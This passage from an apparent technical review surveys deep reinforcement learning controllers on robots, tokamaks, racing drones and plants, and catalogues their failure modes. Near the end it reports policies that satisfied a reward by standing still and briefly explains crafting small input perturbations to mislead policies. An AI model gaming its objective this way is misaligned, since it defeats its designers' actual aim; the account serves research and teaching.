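Having the network output target angles also made training easier, because an untrained network that outputs angles makes the robot stand, whereas one that outputs torques usually makes it fall.

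### ANYmal and other legged robots

ANYmal's motors were the hardest part of the robot to simulate, because they drive the joints through springs and several nested electronic loops. Hwangbo and colleagues spent more than a week tuning a conventional motor model without much success. They then trained a small network to predict each joint's torque from its recent position errors and speeds. Less than four minutes of movement gave over a million samples, because the robot has 12 identical motors.

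To collect training data for the motor model, the researchers moved the robot's feet at 1 to 25 cycles a second and pushed the robot by hand. When the data covered a narrower range of frequencies, the learned model made the simulated robot oscillate. Persistent excitation therefore still matters, although engineers can now provide it in a short experiment instead of during normal operation.

When the robot walked under the finished policies, the motor network's typical error was 0.97 newton-metres, compared with 5.74 for a model of ideal motors. The difference mattered on the real robot, where policies trained with the ideal or the conventional motor model fell before completing a single step.

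Hwangbo and colleagues compared their policies with the best existing controller for ANYmal, which planned the robot's motion by repeated optimisation:

| Measure | Earlier controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed error | 0.231 m/s | 0.143 m/s |
| Average turning-rate error | 0.278 rad/s | 0.174 rad/s |
| Average torque | 11.7 Nm | 8.23 Nm |
| Average mechanical power | 97.3 W | 78.1 W |
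| Top speed | 1.2 m/s | 1.5 m/s |

The top speed comes from a separately trained policy. The other figures come from a test that lasted only 30 seconds, with a new command every two seconds. Both controllers received the same commands on the same robot, however. The earlier controller had to trot, because no other gait it had could reach 1 metre per second. In steady walking it could use a more efficient gait that needed about as little power as the learned policy, but its speed errors were still 1.5 to 2.5 times as large as the learned policy's.

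The main risk was a fall, after which someone normally has to pick the robot up. Hwangbo and colleagues trained another policy to make the robot stand up again. After they relaxed a limit on joint speed, it succeeded from all nine starting positions, including one almost upside down. They used the policies for more than three months without retraining, even after adding about 2 kilograms to the robot and fitting a motor drive with a spring three times as stiff.

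Later work tested the robot on harder terrain. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) describes three learned modules that together perceive obstacles, choose among skills and carry them out. The robot climbed onto a platform 0.9 metres high, using the motors' full torque.

Boston Dynamics kept more of the conventional controller in Spot, its commercial four-legged robot. The company's 2024 article *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes a learned policy that adjusts the settings of a predictive controller, which still plans the steps.

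### Shaping plasma in tokamaks

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to confine a hot plasma in a ring-shaped vessel. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it hold heat, but also makes it drift up or down unless the magnetic coils continually correct its position. The conventional control system uses separate PID loops for the plasma's position and current, precomputed coil currents, and often another loop that estimates and corrects the plasma's shape. Engineers have to redesign much of this system for each new shape.

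Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced all these loops with one network on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The network read magnetic sensors and coil currents, and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. A conventional controller formed the plasma, and in the first test the network took over after 87 milliseconds. The network then also had to keep the plasma vertically stable.

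The simulator was slow, so Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 copies in parallel, and training usually took one to three days. They varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile from trial to trial without giving the policy these values as inputs. The policy had to compute each output within 50 microseconds, but the critic ran only during training, so it could be much larger and have a memory.

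When a coil's current changed direction, a power supply could get stuck at zero if the requested voltage was too low. The simulator didn't reproduce this, so the researchers penalised currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage when it reversed a current.

In the first test, the network was meant to keep the plasma current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the boundary within 2 centimetres. The typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. In another test, the network held a tall plasma so unstable that a vertical deviation would nearly triple in about seven control steps. It also held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

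These experiments did not test a conventional controller on the same tasks. Degrave and colleagues thought that existing methods could probably have held the two plasmas as well, but only after a lot of design work. Their results are therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning makes controllers easier to design than that it improves control. Losing the plasma on a small research machine mostly means losing the rest of a short experiment, whereas a sudden loss in a reactor could damage the vessel.

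The network also left small steady errors, for example in the plasma's height-to-width ratio. A PID controller removes such errors because its integral term keeps growing until they are gone, but a network without memory cannot accumulate past errors in this way. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), a follow-up by Google DeepMind and the TCV team, lists steady errors, limited accuracy and long training as the method's main drawbacks compared with conventional feedback. It reports improvements in all three, with new experiments on TCV.

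The approach has since spread to other machines. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes its first use for magnetic control on DIII-D, a mid-sized American tokamak. The policy reached its targets in the first discharge without further tuning.

In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to take a small plasma through its whole start-up on a simulator of the Chinese tokamak EAST. In 1,024 simulated tests, the policy formed the required shape 86% of the time and held it to the end 58% of the time. It succeeded to the end in about 73% of tests with low and medium target currents, but in only 28% of those with the highest. The researchers believe the machine couldn't reach many of these highest currents without extra heating. A conventional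 controller kept the plasma vertically stable throughout.

Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, simulate a plasma on the scale of ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France. Their policy adjusts the plasma's current, heating and height every half second to control its stored energy and its safety factor, a measure of how tightly the magnetic field lines twist. They trained the policy on one model of heat transport and tested it on two others, also changing the heating and density settings. They report that it kept control without retraining. However, they trained only one policy and tested it only in other simulator configurations.

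That policy outputs changes to the existing settings instead of new settings. The settings therefore accumulate the network's outputs, much as an integral term accumulates error. This should help remove steady errors but doesn't guarantee it. The EAST policy also outputs changes, and in two of three example runs it left the plasma current about 2 kiloamperes below target.

On TCV itself, Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026), in *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, used a network for a smaller part of the control task. They trained it, without reinforcement learning, to imitate a slow physics program that calculates the coil currents for a desired plasma shape. Classical controllers then produce those currents and keep the plasma in position. They chose this arrangement partly because letting a network control the coils directly raises concerns about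 machine protection. In experiments, the network's currents shaped the plasma more accurately than the usual ones, which are computed before each discharge.

### Racing drones against human champions

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions in 2022 over three laps of a 75-metre indoor track. One network found the gates in the camera image, and conventional software combined the result with motion-sensor data to estimate the drone's position and speed. The policy, a network with two layers of 128 units, then chose the total thrust and rotation rates. The drone's PID flight controller turned these into motor commands, as it does for a human pilot.

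Kaufmann and colleagues flew the first version of the policy for about 50 seconds while an external camera system recorded the drone's true motion. They used these data to model the errors in the simulator and in the drone's estimate of its own position. Then they added both error models to the simulator, instead of randomising the drone's dynamics, and trained the policy further.

Swift won 15 of 25 races. If it had been evenly matched with its opponents, it would still have won at least that many about a fifth of the time, so the wins alone don't prove that Swift was better. Its lap times are stronger evidence. Over hundreds of laps it was faster on average and more consistent, and its best race was half a second quicker than any human's. It also reacted faster, with a delay of 40 milliseconds compared with about 220 for an expert pilot, but its camera took only 30 images a second, a quarter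 as many as the pilots' cameras.

Swift lost four races by hitting a gate, four by colliding with its opponent and two by being slower. It had no information about its opponent's position, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. Human pilots could slow down when they had a clear lead. They could also often fly on after a crash, which Swift had not learned to do.

Swift also needed the external cameras to collect its training data. A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned them and allowed each autonomous drone only one camera and its motion sensors. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, from Delft University of Technology. Its policy, a network with only three layers of 64 units, sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second, without a conventional flight controller. For most versions of the policy, the team varied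 nearly all of the simulated drone's parameters by 40% or more.

The Delft drone's best time for two laps was 16.56 seconds, while the human pilots' recorded times in the knockout races ranged from about 19 to 24 seconds. The drone beat three human champions in a row, although the organisers recorded no finishing time for either drone in the final. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports that the third-placed autonomous team took 36.8 seconds in the time trial.

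Bahnam and colleagues trained several policies with different balances of speed and safety. The most reliable one took about 23 seconds and completed 38 of its 43 flights. The simulator predicted lap times well but predicted crash rates poorly, because it left out the occasional large errors in vision. The team came only third in a race with four drones flying at once, since its drone had no way of avoiding the others.

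Human pilots still win some contests. *On Your Own* (2025) reports races without external sensors in which the human's best lap was 5.04 seconds and the autonomous drone's was 5.60. Other researchers are trying to make the learned part of the system do more. The policy in *SkyDreamer* (2025) computes motor commands directly from a rough outline of the gates in the camera image, without a separate estimate of the drone's position.

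### Learned policies compared with predictive control

Predictive control searches for good inputs at every step while the machine is running, whereas reinforcement learning does its searching in advance. The finished policy therefore needs little computation to run. ANYmal's network, for example, took 25 microseconds per decision.

Song and colleagues made the most careful comparison of learned and predictive control, testing a learned policy and two predictive controllers on a racing drone. One predictive controller followed a minimum-time trajectory that had taken hours to compute. The other, called contouring control, followed a path but could adjust its speed along it. All three used the same simple model of the drone, and the learned policy's training also varied the model's thrust and drag. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful runs for each.

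| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

When the simulator matched the design model, both predictive controllers were faster but less reliable. A minimum-time trajectory uses nearly all the available thrust, which leaves little to correct a deviation. The example plant with a limited actuator had the same problem at x = 5, where holding the deviation steady required the actuator's full output.

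To find out why learning did better, Song and colleagues trained another policy on the predictive controller's own objective, which was to stay close to the trajectory. This policy followed the trajectory less accurately than the predictive controller, and both performed badly in the realistic simulator. A policy trained to make progress through the gates still completed the course in that simulator, even without randomisation. The advantage therefore came mainly from the objective. After drifting off the planned line, a policy trained for progress can take a new one, while a tracking controller steers back towards a trajectory that may no longer be possible.

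The real-drone results understate how well predictive control can perform. Engineers had already made both predictive controllers reliable on the same track by having them fly more cautiously, with lap times of 6.12 and 5.8 seconds. The learned policy was 8 to 13% faster than that, which is decisive in a race but would matter less on most machines. Song and colleagues' policy also relied on external cameras for its position.

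Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift with a predictive controller, but only in simulation. The predictive controller was fastest under ideal conditions, but both it and a policy trained with domain randomisation alone failed to complete a lap when the dynamics or measurements became realistic. Only Swift's policy, which had trained on data from real flights, succeeded in every condition. The other methods all improved when given the same data on measurement errors, though none was as reliable as Swift. Real data therefore accounted for at least part of Swift's advantage.

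*Race to Recovery* (2026) surveys the field and concludes that reinforcement learning has overtaken predictive control for vehicles at the limit of handling. The direct comparisons on drones support this for racing. Some of its other evidence is weaker, because wins over human drivers in the video game Gran Turismo don't test predictive control or a real car.

TCV has now run both predictive and reinforcement-learning controllers. According to Wang and colleagues, TCV's predictive controller uses a linear model that is accurate only near the target shape, while reinforcement learning has to overcome differences between the simulator and the machine. Predictive control is easier to change, because an engineer can tighten a limit on a coil's current and run the controller again at once, while a learned policy may need retraining.

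### Balloons, a chemical plant and data centres

Some of the longest trials have been on much slower plants. Loon, a company owned by Alphabet, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. A balloon could steer only by moving up or down to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (2020), Bellemare and colleagues trained a policy on simulated winds to keep a balloon near a ground station. The policy chose whether the balloon should rise, descend or stay at the same height, and conventional equipment carried out the command. In a 39-day test over the Pacific, the policy outperformed Loon's existing algorithm. After a bad decision, the balloon would usually drift out of range for a while. Alphabet closed Loon in 2021 for commercial reasons.

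Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, tried reinforcement learning on a distillation column at a chemical plant in early 2022. Operators had been adjusting the valves by hand because conventional automatic control had not worked on the column. Yokogawa announced that its learned controller ran the column for 35 days and kept the product within specification, and the plant's owner adopted it permanently the following year. The method represents the policy with simpler functions than a deep network. Poor control would mainly have meant substandard product and wasted energy, and the plant's normal control system remained in place.

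In 2016 DeepMind's networks recommended cooling settings to human operators in Google's data centres, and by 2018 the system was choosing the settings itself every five minutes. The local control system checked each setting against limits set by the operators, who could return to conventional control at any time. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%. In the 2022 paper *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo and colleagues reported savings of about 9% and 13% at two other sites. Differences between buildings and between baselines may explain much of the gap.

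### General robot models

Each policy described so far learned to control one machine for a narrow set of tasks. Since then, companies have built general robot models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (Gaba, Rana and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layers, in which the large model selects the action, other software works out the joint angles, and fast conventional feedback controllers drive the motors. These models learn mostly from recorded demonstrations and other existing data, and less from trial and error.

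If someone asks such a robot for the red cup on the left side of a table, a language model identifies the requested action and object, and a model trained on both images and text finds the cup in the camera image. The system then plans a path, chooses a grip that suits the cup's size and fragility, and corrects the movement as new images arrive. Gaba and colleagues list scarce training data, fine control and the gap between simulation and reality among the remaining problems.

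## How deep reinforcement learning controllers fail, set against the older concerns

Engineers had studied how learned controllers could fail for decades before deep reinforcement learning reached real machines, and most of their concerns still apply. The exception is the instability of online learning, which largely disappeared once engineers froze the weights before use. Faulty rewards and misleading inputs had precedents in older controllers, but they matter more now.

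| Concern | Earlier case | Deep reinforcement learning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodelled dynamics | Rohrs's counterexample | Falls, shaking limbs, hot motors | Hardware |
| Limited region of validity | Networks that go flat outside their data | Collisions in situations missing from training | Hardware |
| No guarantee of stability | Proofs that hold only for the design model | Chaotic motion | Simulation |
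| Results that are hard to reproduce | Few comparisons with conventional control | Large differences between repeated training runs | Simulation |
| Instability of online learning | The MIT rule, bursting, the F-15's weights | Absent while the weights are frozen | Hardware |
| Wrong objective | A predictive controller that saves too much effort | Standing still instead of walking | Simulation |
| Misleading measurements | Electrical noise on the X-15 | Small deliberate changes to the inputs | Simulation |

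### The simulation-to-reality gap

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulator and the machine, from the performance gap of a particular policy. The performance gap is |J_sim − J_real|, where J is the policy's average total reward in the simulator or on the machine.

The same reality gap can produce very different performance gaps for two policies. For the plant x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k), training in a simulator without delay favours a gain of 1.2, which makes the state diverge on a machine with a one-step delay. A gain of 0.5 is slower but works on both. Training can therefore select the policy that depends most on the simulator's errors, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies may score well just by exploiting them.

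This happened on ANYmal, the four-legged robot. The policies that fell before completing a step had trained with overly simple motor models. Hwangbo and colleagues saw the limbs shake violently and thought delays were the probable cause. One of the two failed motor models did include several delays, tuned to real data. But each motor drives its joint through a spring, and the motor's response time depends on the size of the movement, which makes the delays hard to set by hand.

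Simulators also leave out many other effects. A battery's voltage drops under a heavy load, so a robot has less torque available just when it accelerates hardest. Manufacturers build filters and rate limits into motor firmware that robot engineers usually can't inspect. The electronics that drive the motors add a further delay of hundreds of microseconds. Contact between a foot or gripper and a surface is especially difficult to simulate, because real materials deform, stick and slip in ways that fast simulators only approximate.

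Engineers can check a simulator by running several policies in it and on the real machine, then correlating the two sets of scores. If the correlation is near 1, a policy that improves in simulation will usually improve in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a simulator may produce good policies on average and still have a low correlation. Engineers then have to test most changes on the machine. The correlation can also depend on what is measured. The Delft racing team's simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates poorly.

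### Oscillating motor commands

Small drones often have a milder form of the same problem. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) describes policies trained with a five-part reward that included a penalty on high motor acceleration. Their control was consistently smooth in simulation, but in real flight the motor commands oscillated at high frequency, which heated the motors and drained power.

*Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) added a smoothness penalty to the training of the policy instead of to the reward. One term penalises the difference between successive commands, and another the difference between the commands for two nearly identical states. On a real quadrotor, the smoother policies cut power consumption by almost 80%.

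The one-line plant suggests why this helps. With u = −Kx, moving x by 0.1 changes the command by 0.1K, so a penalty on that change pushes the gain down. A lower gain passes on less sensor noise and tolerates more delay. The smoothness terms thus trade response speed for a larger stability margin, roughly as a conventional designer would, although nobody calculates the margin.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV* (2023) reports that policies trained with these terms occasionally commanded excessive thrust, because the terms limit how fast a command changes but not how large it is. A third term then pulled each rotor's thrust towards a quarter of the drone's weight, the amount needed to hover. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) still described oscillating commands as a frequent result of transferring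 policies to hardware, and used all three kinds of term to counter them.

### Outside the training range

A network fitted on a bounded range can be badly wrong outside it, as in the doubling plant example, where the boundary was at 4/3. A policy's training range is the set of situations the simulator happened to produce.

ANYmal's walking policy was trained on forward speeds of up to 1 metre per second. It stayed stable under any combination of commands within its training range, and it reliably reached 1.2 metres per second when commanded to go slightly faster than that. A larger change in the task needed another network. Hwangbo and colleagues trained separate policies for fast running and for getting up after a fall, and they list as a limitation that a network trained in one session has only one kind of behaviour.

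The racing drones are clearer examples of failure on hardware. Neither Swift nor the Delft drone could avoid other drones, and both lost races because of this.

In the 1990s, an engineer could often describe the fitted range by giving an interval for each of a few variables. That is much harder for a policy with dozens of inputs, and a description of the inputs alone would not have revealed that Swift's training lacked other drones. Simulators also start trials in ways the real world can't copy. Aljalbout and colleagues mention objects placed at exact positions with preset speeds, so the robot trains in situations different from those it will meet. Real robots can also have safety cut-offs or speed limits that never took effect in the simulator.

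### Chaotic closed loops

The older stability proofs relied on assumptions that were hard to check, but a deep policy usually comes with no proof at all. Researchers can still measure how the closed loop responds to a small disturbance, using the Lyapunov exponent. (It shares a name with the Lyapunov function but is a different tool.) Start two copies of the loop a tiny distance d(0) apart and let both run for t steps. The largest exponent is

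λ = (1/t) ln[d(t)/d(0)],

in the limit of a very small starting distance and a very long run. For x(k+1) = (1.2 − K) x(k), each step multiplies the distance by |1.2 − K|, so λ = ln|1.2 − K|. A gain of 0.5 gives −0.36, and the two copies converge. A gain of 0.1 gives +0.10, and they separate.

The state can stay bounded even when the exponent is positive. Take the doubling plant, x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), with an actuator that can only push fully one way or the other. The controller applies u = −1 when x is positive and u = +1 when x is negative. If the state starts between −1 and 1, it stays in that range, but the distance between two nearby states doubles at every step until they are on opposite sides of zero. Two copies started at 0.3 and 0.3001 are at 0.60 and −0.58 after 13 steps. This motion is chaotic. The loop meets the definition of ultimate boundedness, yet a measurement accurate to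 0.0001 isn't enough to predict its state 20 steps ahead.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the exponents of trained policies on seven simulated tasks. They classed a loop as chaotic if its largest exponent was positive while the sum of all its exponents was negative. A small cloud of states then stretches in at least one direction while its total volume shrinks. (The doubling plant has a single exponent, so this test doesn't suit it. The switch in the input at zero is what keeps it bounded.)

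The experiments covered three algorithms: SAC and TD3, which learn without a model of the plant, and Dreamer V3, which learns a model and trains its policy on that model's predictions. On the three simple tasks, which were moving a point mass, balancing a pole and swinging one up, SAC and TD3 had negative Lyapunov exponents, so their control loops were not chaotic. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even on these tasks. All three algorithms produced chaotic loops on the four tasks with a two-legged walker or a running "cheetah". The exponents were zero with no control input, so the policies caused the chaos.

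On the walking task, Dreamer V3's exponent was about 0.16. At that rate, a disturbance of 0.0001 grows to 1 in under 60 steps. The average score was still about 950 out of 1000, so a chaotic gait can perform well most of the time. But with a SAC policy on the same task, changing the torso's starting angle by at most 0.0005 degrees led to large differences in total reward between individual runs.

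Young and Pugeault first tried to fix this by penalizing Dreamer V3 for disagreement among three of its predictions of the future. The Lyapunov exponent fell from 0.17 to 0.07 when the walker just had to stand, but only from 0.16 to 0.14 when it had to walk, and it rose slightly on the pole swing-up task. Most of the control loops were still chaotic.

Their second repair works better. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, argue that part of the problem is the reward. The usual reward for a walking humanoid depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso, so the policy has little reason to correct small differences in the limbs. GIFT takes a trained policy, runs it for 1000 steps from each of 128 starting positions, and keeps the run with the highest score as a reference. Training then continues with a new reward,

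r = 1 / [1 + (κd)²].

To compute d, the method finds the point of the reference run nearest to the present observation and looks up the point that came after it. The distance d is how far the robot's next observation is from that following point. With κ at about 2.4, the reward is 1 for an exact match and one half at a distance of 0.42. Every measured quantity now counts, not only the torso. These are the largest exponents before and after:

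| Simulated task | SAC | SAC with GIFT | PPO | PPO with GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 0.066 | 0.005 | 0.046 | 0.053 |
| Walker, running | 0.084 | 0.011 | 0.107 | 0.064 |
| Humanoid, walking | 0.192 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Humanoid, running | 0.206 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.006 |

GIFT made the SAC controllers much less sensitive to disturbances. Before GIFT, a disturbance to the walking humanoid grew 10,000-fold in about 50 steps; afterwards, it grew only about 30-fold over a whole 1000-step trial. Average scores on the humanoid tasks also rose by 9%, because chaotic motion had sometimes made the robot fall. However, all the exponents remain positive, so the loops are still not strictly stable.

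Young and Pugeault's summary describes a roughly tenfold reduction in the exponents for both algorithms, but PPO's fell by a factor of about three at best and rose slightly on the two-legged walker's walking task. On the walking humanoid, PPO scored under 30 out of 1000 before GIFT and under 4 after, so its low exponents there come from a robot that had hardly learned to walk.

Both studies used three training runs per case, and neither involved a physical machine. GIFT also turns the task into following a fixed trajectory. Song and colleagues found that racing-drone policies trained to follow a trajectory did badly once the simulator became more realistic, while those trained to make progress still worked. GIFT's stability might therefore come with less tolerance of modelling errors, which is worth testing before anyone uses it on a robot. Young and Pugeault expect difficulty when a robot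 starts far from the reference or can't observe its whole state.

### Differences between training runs

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and the trial inputs. A number called the seed determines all of them, so changing only the seed repeats the same experiment with different random numbers.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated cheetah ten times with TRPO, the algorithm that also trained ANYmal, changing only the random seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. A statistical test found a difference between the groups (p = 0.0016), even though both used the same algorithm. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so some splits will look different by chance. The result is still a problem for the field, because researchers were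 publishing comparisons based on groups of five or fewer runs.

Other details mattered as much as the seed. Three published versions of TRPO, with the same network size, scored about 1940, 830 and 210 on the cheetah. A simulated hopping leg trained with PPO scored 2790 when the network had two layers of 64 units, and 61 when the layers had 400 and 300. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the larger network needed other settings changed to match. That is a fair explanation, but it also shows how much a published score can depend on tuning that readers don't see.

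*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) uses a standard statistical method to calculate how many runs a comparison needs. Suppose one algorithm is truly better than another by one standard deviation of the results across runs. With five runs of each algorithm, the usual test detects the difference less than a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 17 runs of each, or more than 60 if the difference is half as large.

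Wide variation in performance between training seeds affects research more than it affects a machine already in use. It slows development and makes published comparisons less trustworthy, but a company installs one network with frozen weights and can test it for as long as it likes. The variation becomes a safety problem if engineers train twenty policies, install the one that did best in a short test, and trust its score, because the highest score usually reflects luck as well as ability.

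### Simple linear policies

Earlier researchers asked whether a network was any better than a conventional controller on the same plant. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) asked the same question about deep reinforcement learning in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. They replaced the network with a weighted sum of the measurements for each input to the plant, and found the weights by random search.

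The method changes all the weights by a small random amount in one direction, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and compares the two total rewards. For the plant x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k), starting at x = 1 with K = 0.5, gains of 0.6 and 0.4 give rewards of −0.36 and −0.64. The slope is 0.28/0.2 = 1.4, the same value the policy gradient gave earlier, but here the policy chose no inputs at random. Mania and colleagues also rescaled the measurements and the steps, and on some tasks used only the most promising directions.

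They compared their results with published figures for deep methods, some of which they had to read off graphs:

| Simulated task | Training steps | Linear policy | Best deep result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 million | 361 | about 120 (TRPO) |
| Hopper | 2 million | 3306 | about 3000 (SAC) |
| Walker | 1 million | 894 | about 3500 (PPO) |
| Walker | 5 million | 4205 | about 3500 (SAC) |
| Cheetah | 10 million | 5024 | about 11,500 (SAC) |
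| Ant | 10 million | 2072 | about 2500 (SAC) |

The linear policies won about half of these comparisons. They also reached the highest reward then reported for the humanoid, over 11,500. Training them took at least 15 times less computing than the fastest competing method, so Mania and colleagues could repeat it with 100 random seeds. Training succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on the walker. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. Because these policies were linear, the variation between runs isn't peculiar to neural networks.

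*Exploration in Action Space* (2020) attributes the success of random search to the small number of dimensions it explores. In its example, random search explores 17 parameters, while a method that randomises every action over a long trial explores 6000 choices. By this reasoning, the advantage should shrink when trials are short or when policies have many weights, as policies that work from camera images must.

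The comparison showed that these benchmark tasks were poor evidence that deep networks were needed. It did not show that linear policies could race a drone or control a plasma, and on the cheetah task a deep policy scored more than twice as high. The networks used on real machines are often quite small, like those on the racing drones.

Researchers have known since 2017 how to report such results properly, but practice has changed slowly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) devotes one of its seven parts to building and evaluating these systems, including their common failures. Yet the GIFT experiments used three seeds, and the ITER-scale plasma study by Choi, Nam and Seo trained only one policy. A simple baseline and a few dozen seeds would make many simulated results much more convincing, while on hardware, repeated trials of the installed policy matter more.

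### Rewards satisfied in unwanted ways

The humanoid task that Mania and colleagues used also had a badly designed reward, which gave 5 points for every step on which the robot had not fallen. A robot that stands still for 1000 steps scores nearly 5000 points, whereas one that is beginning to walk and scores 7 points a step, but falls after 100 steps, scores 700. Random search found policies that stood still. Earlier researchers had treated scores of 2500 or 5280 as success on this task, but Mania and colleagues considered both thresholds meaningless as a test of walking. They removed the bonus during training.

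Engineers sometimes gave controllers the wrong objective before reinforcement learning too. The one-step predictive controller with too heavy a penalty on control effort minimised its objective correctly but made its plant unstable. Deep reinforcement learning makes such mistakes more likely because it searches far more behaviours and the engineer can't work out in advance which one best meets the objective.

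Most of the clear examples so far come from simulation, where engineers can see the odd behaviour and rewrite the reward before running the controller on a robot. Hwangbo and colleagues needed about two days to tune the reward for walking and about a week for getting up after a fall, largely because hard impacts, fast leg swings and blows to fragile parts were difficult to express as penalties. Swift is a mild example on hardware, because it flew for speed although the aim was to win.

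Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, recommend reporting each part of a reward separately, such as time taken and energy used, because a single total can hide that a policy does very well on one part and badly on another. They also recommend looking at both the worst cases and the average.

### Small changes that mislead a policy

Sensor noise changes a policy's inputs in random directions, so much of its effect on the output cancels. An attacker who knows the weights can choose errors whose effects all add up. Suppose a policy's output is a weighted sum of 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Random errors of 0.01 in every input typically move the output by about 0.01. If the attacker gives each error the same sign as its weight, the output moves by 0.1, ten times as far, though each error is still 0.01. With 10,000 inputs,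 as in a small camera image, the ratio is 100.

Young and Pugeault report that Huang and colleagues used this method on deep policies in 2017, and that a small amount of chosen noise in every observation spoiled the policies' performance. Kos and Song found that the attack needn't happen at every step, and Lin and colleagues succeeded by attacking only when the choice of action mattered most. A chaotic loop may be even more vulnerable, since Young and Pugeault showed that one tiny disturbance can change everything that follows.

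These experiments tested deliberate attacks on simulated agents. An attacker who can alter the sensor signals inside a robot could probably do more harm more directly, so the risk seems greatest for policies that use camera images, which outsiders can influence. Accidents can also mislead a controller. On the X-15, electrical noise happened to contain the frequency that the adaptive system treated as a sign of excessive gain.

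### Where the problems of online learning return

The MIT rule's instability, slow drift and bursting can't occur when the weights are frozen, because no learning rule is running. Hwangbo and colleagues used the same policies for over three months while the robot wore down and its parts changed. Freezing the weights therefore addresses the concern that had dominated the field since the 1950s, but a frozen policy can handle only the variations it met in training.

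Some newer policies get round this limit by adapting without changing their weights. Aljalbout and colleagues describe rapid motor adaptation, in which one network estimates current conditions, such as the robot's load or ground friction, and the policy uses that estimate as an extra input. They note that such methods are inspired by adaptive control. Because the estimate changes while the robot runs, it forms a second feedback loop of the kind that caused trouble before.

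A crude estimator for the one-line plant calculates a from the latest step as [x(k+1) − u(k)]/x(k) and uses the result as the gain. If the reading of x(k+1) is wrong by 0.01, the estimate is also wrong by 0.01 at x = 1, which is harmless. At x = 0.01 it is wrong by 1, and the gain could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.2, the limits of stability. As in bursting, good control drives x toward zero and so removes the information the estimator needs. A trained estimator is much safer because it averages over many readings and its output stays within a limited range, but it still can't estimate how slippery the floor is while the robot stands still.

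Policies that keep changing their weights while running on the machine face the old problem in full. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that such a learner has no separate practice period and must behave acceptably throughout. Hwangbo and colleagues give the risk of sudden, chaotic behaviour during training as one reason researchers had trained on real legged robots only in simple or limited cases. The safeguards from adaptive control have close equivalents in machine learning, but the usual performance guarantee differs. Gaudio and colleagues explain that machine-learning theory evaluates an online learner by its regret, which is the total loss it incurs beyond that of the best fixed setting, and that the goal is for average regret per step to tend to zero. A learner could crash once and still meet that standard if it ran long enough afterwards.

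Retraining a controller between tests creates a slower adaptation loop, even if its weights are frozen during operation. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend testing a policy on the machine, correcting the simulator, and training again. Each new policy may then reach speeds or movements for which nobody has checked the corrected simulator. Anderson's advice for adaptive controllers, to change the controller a little and identify the plant again, also applies here.

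### The obstacles of 2019, seen from 2026

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside research. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, then built them into a set of simulated tasks, so that researchers could measure how much each one harms a learning algorithm. Seven years after the original list, some have become much smaller:

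| Obstacle in 2019 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Learning from another controller's records | General robot models rely on recorded demonstrations, but good data are scarce |
| Learning on the machine from little data | Simulation mostly avoids this, and a few minutes of real data can be enough |
| Many measurements and inputs | Largely solved where a good simulator exists: one network set 19 tokamak coils |
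| Safety limits | Remains |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Varied training helps, but simulators rarely include wear and temperature |
| Rewards that are hard to specify | Remains |
| Operators who want explanations | Remains |
| Computing each action in time | Solved for small networks, difficult again for large robot models |
| Long or unknown delays | Manageable if engineers can measure and simulate them |

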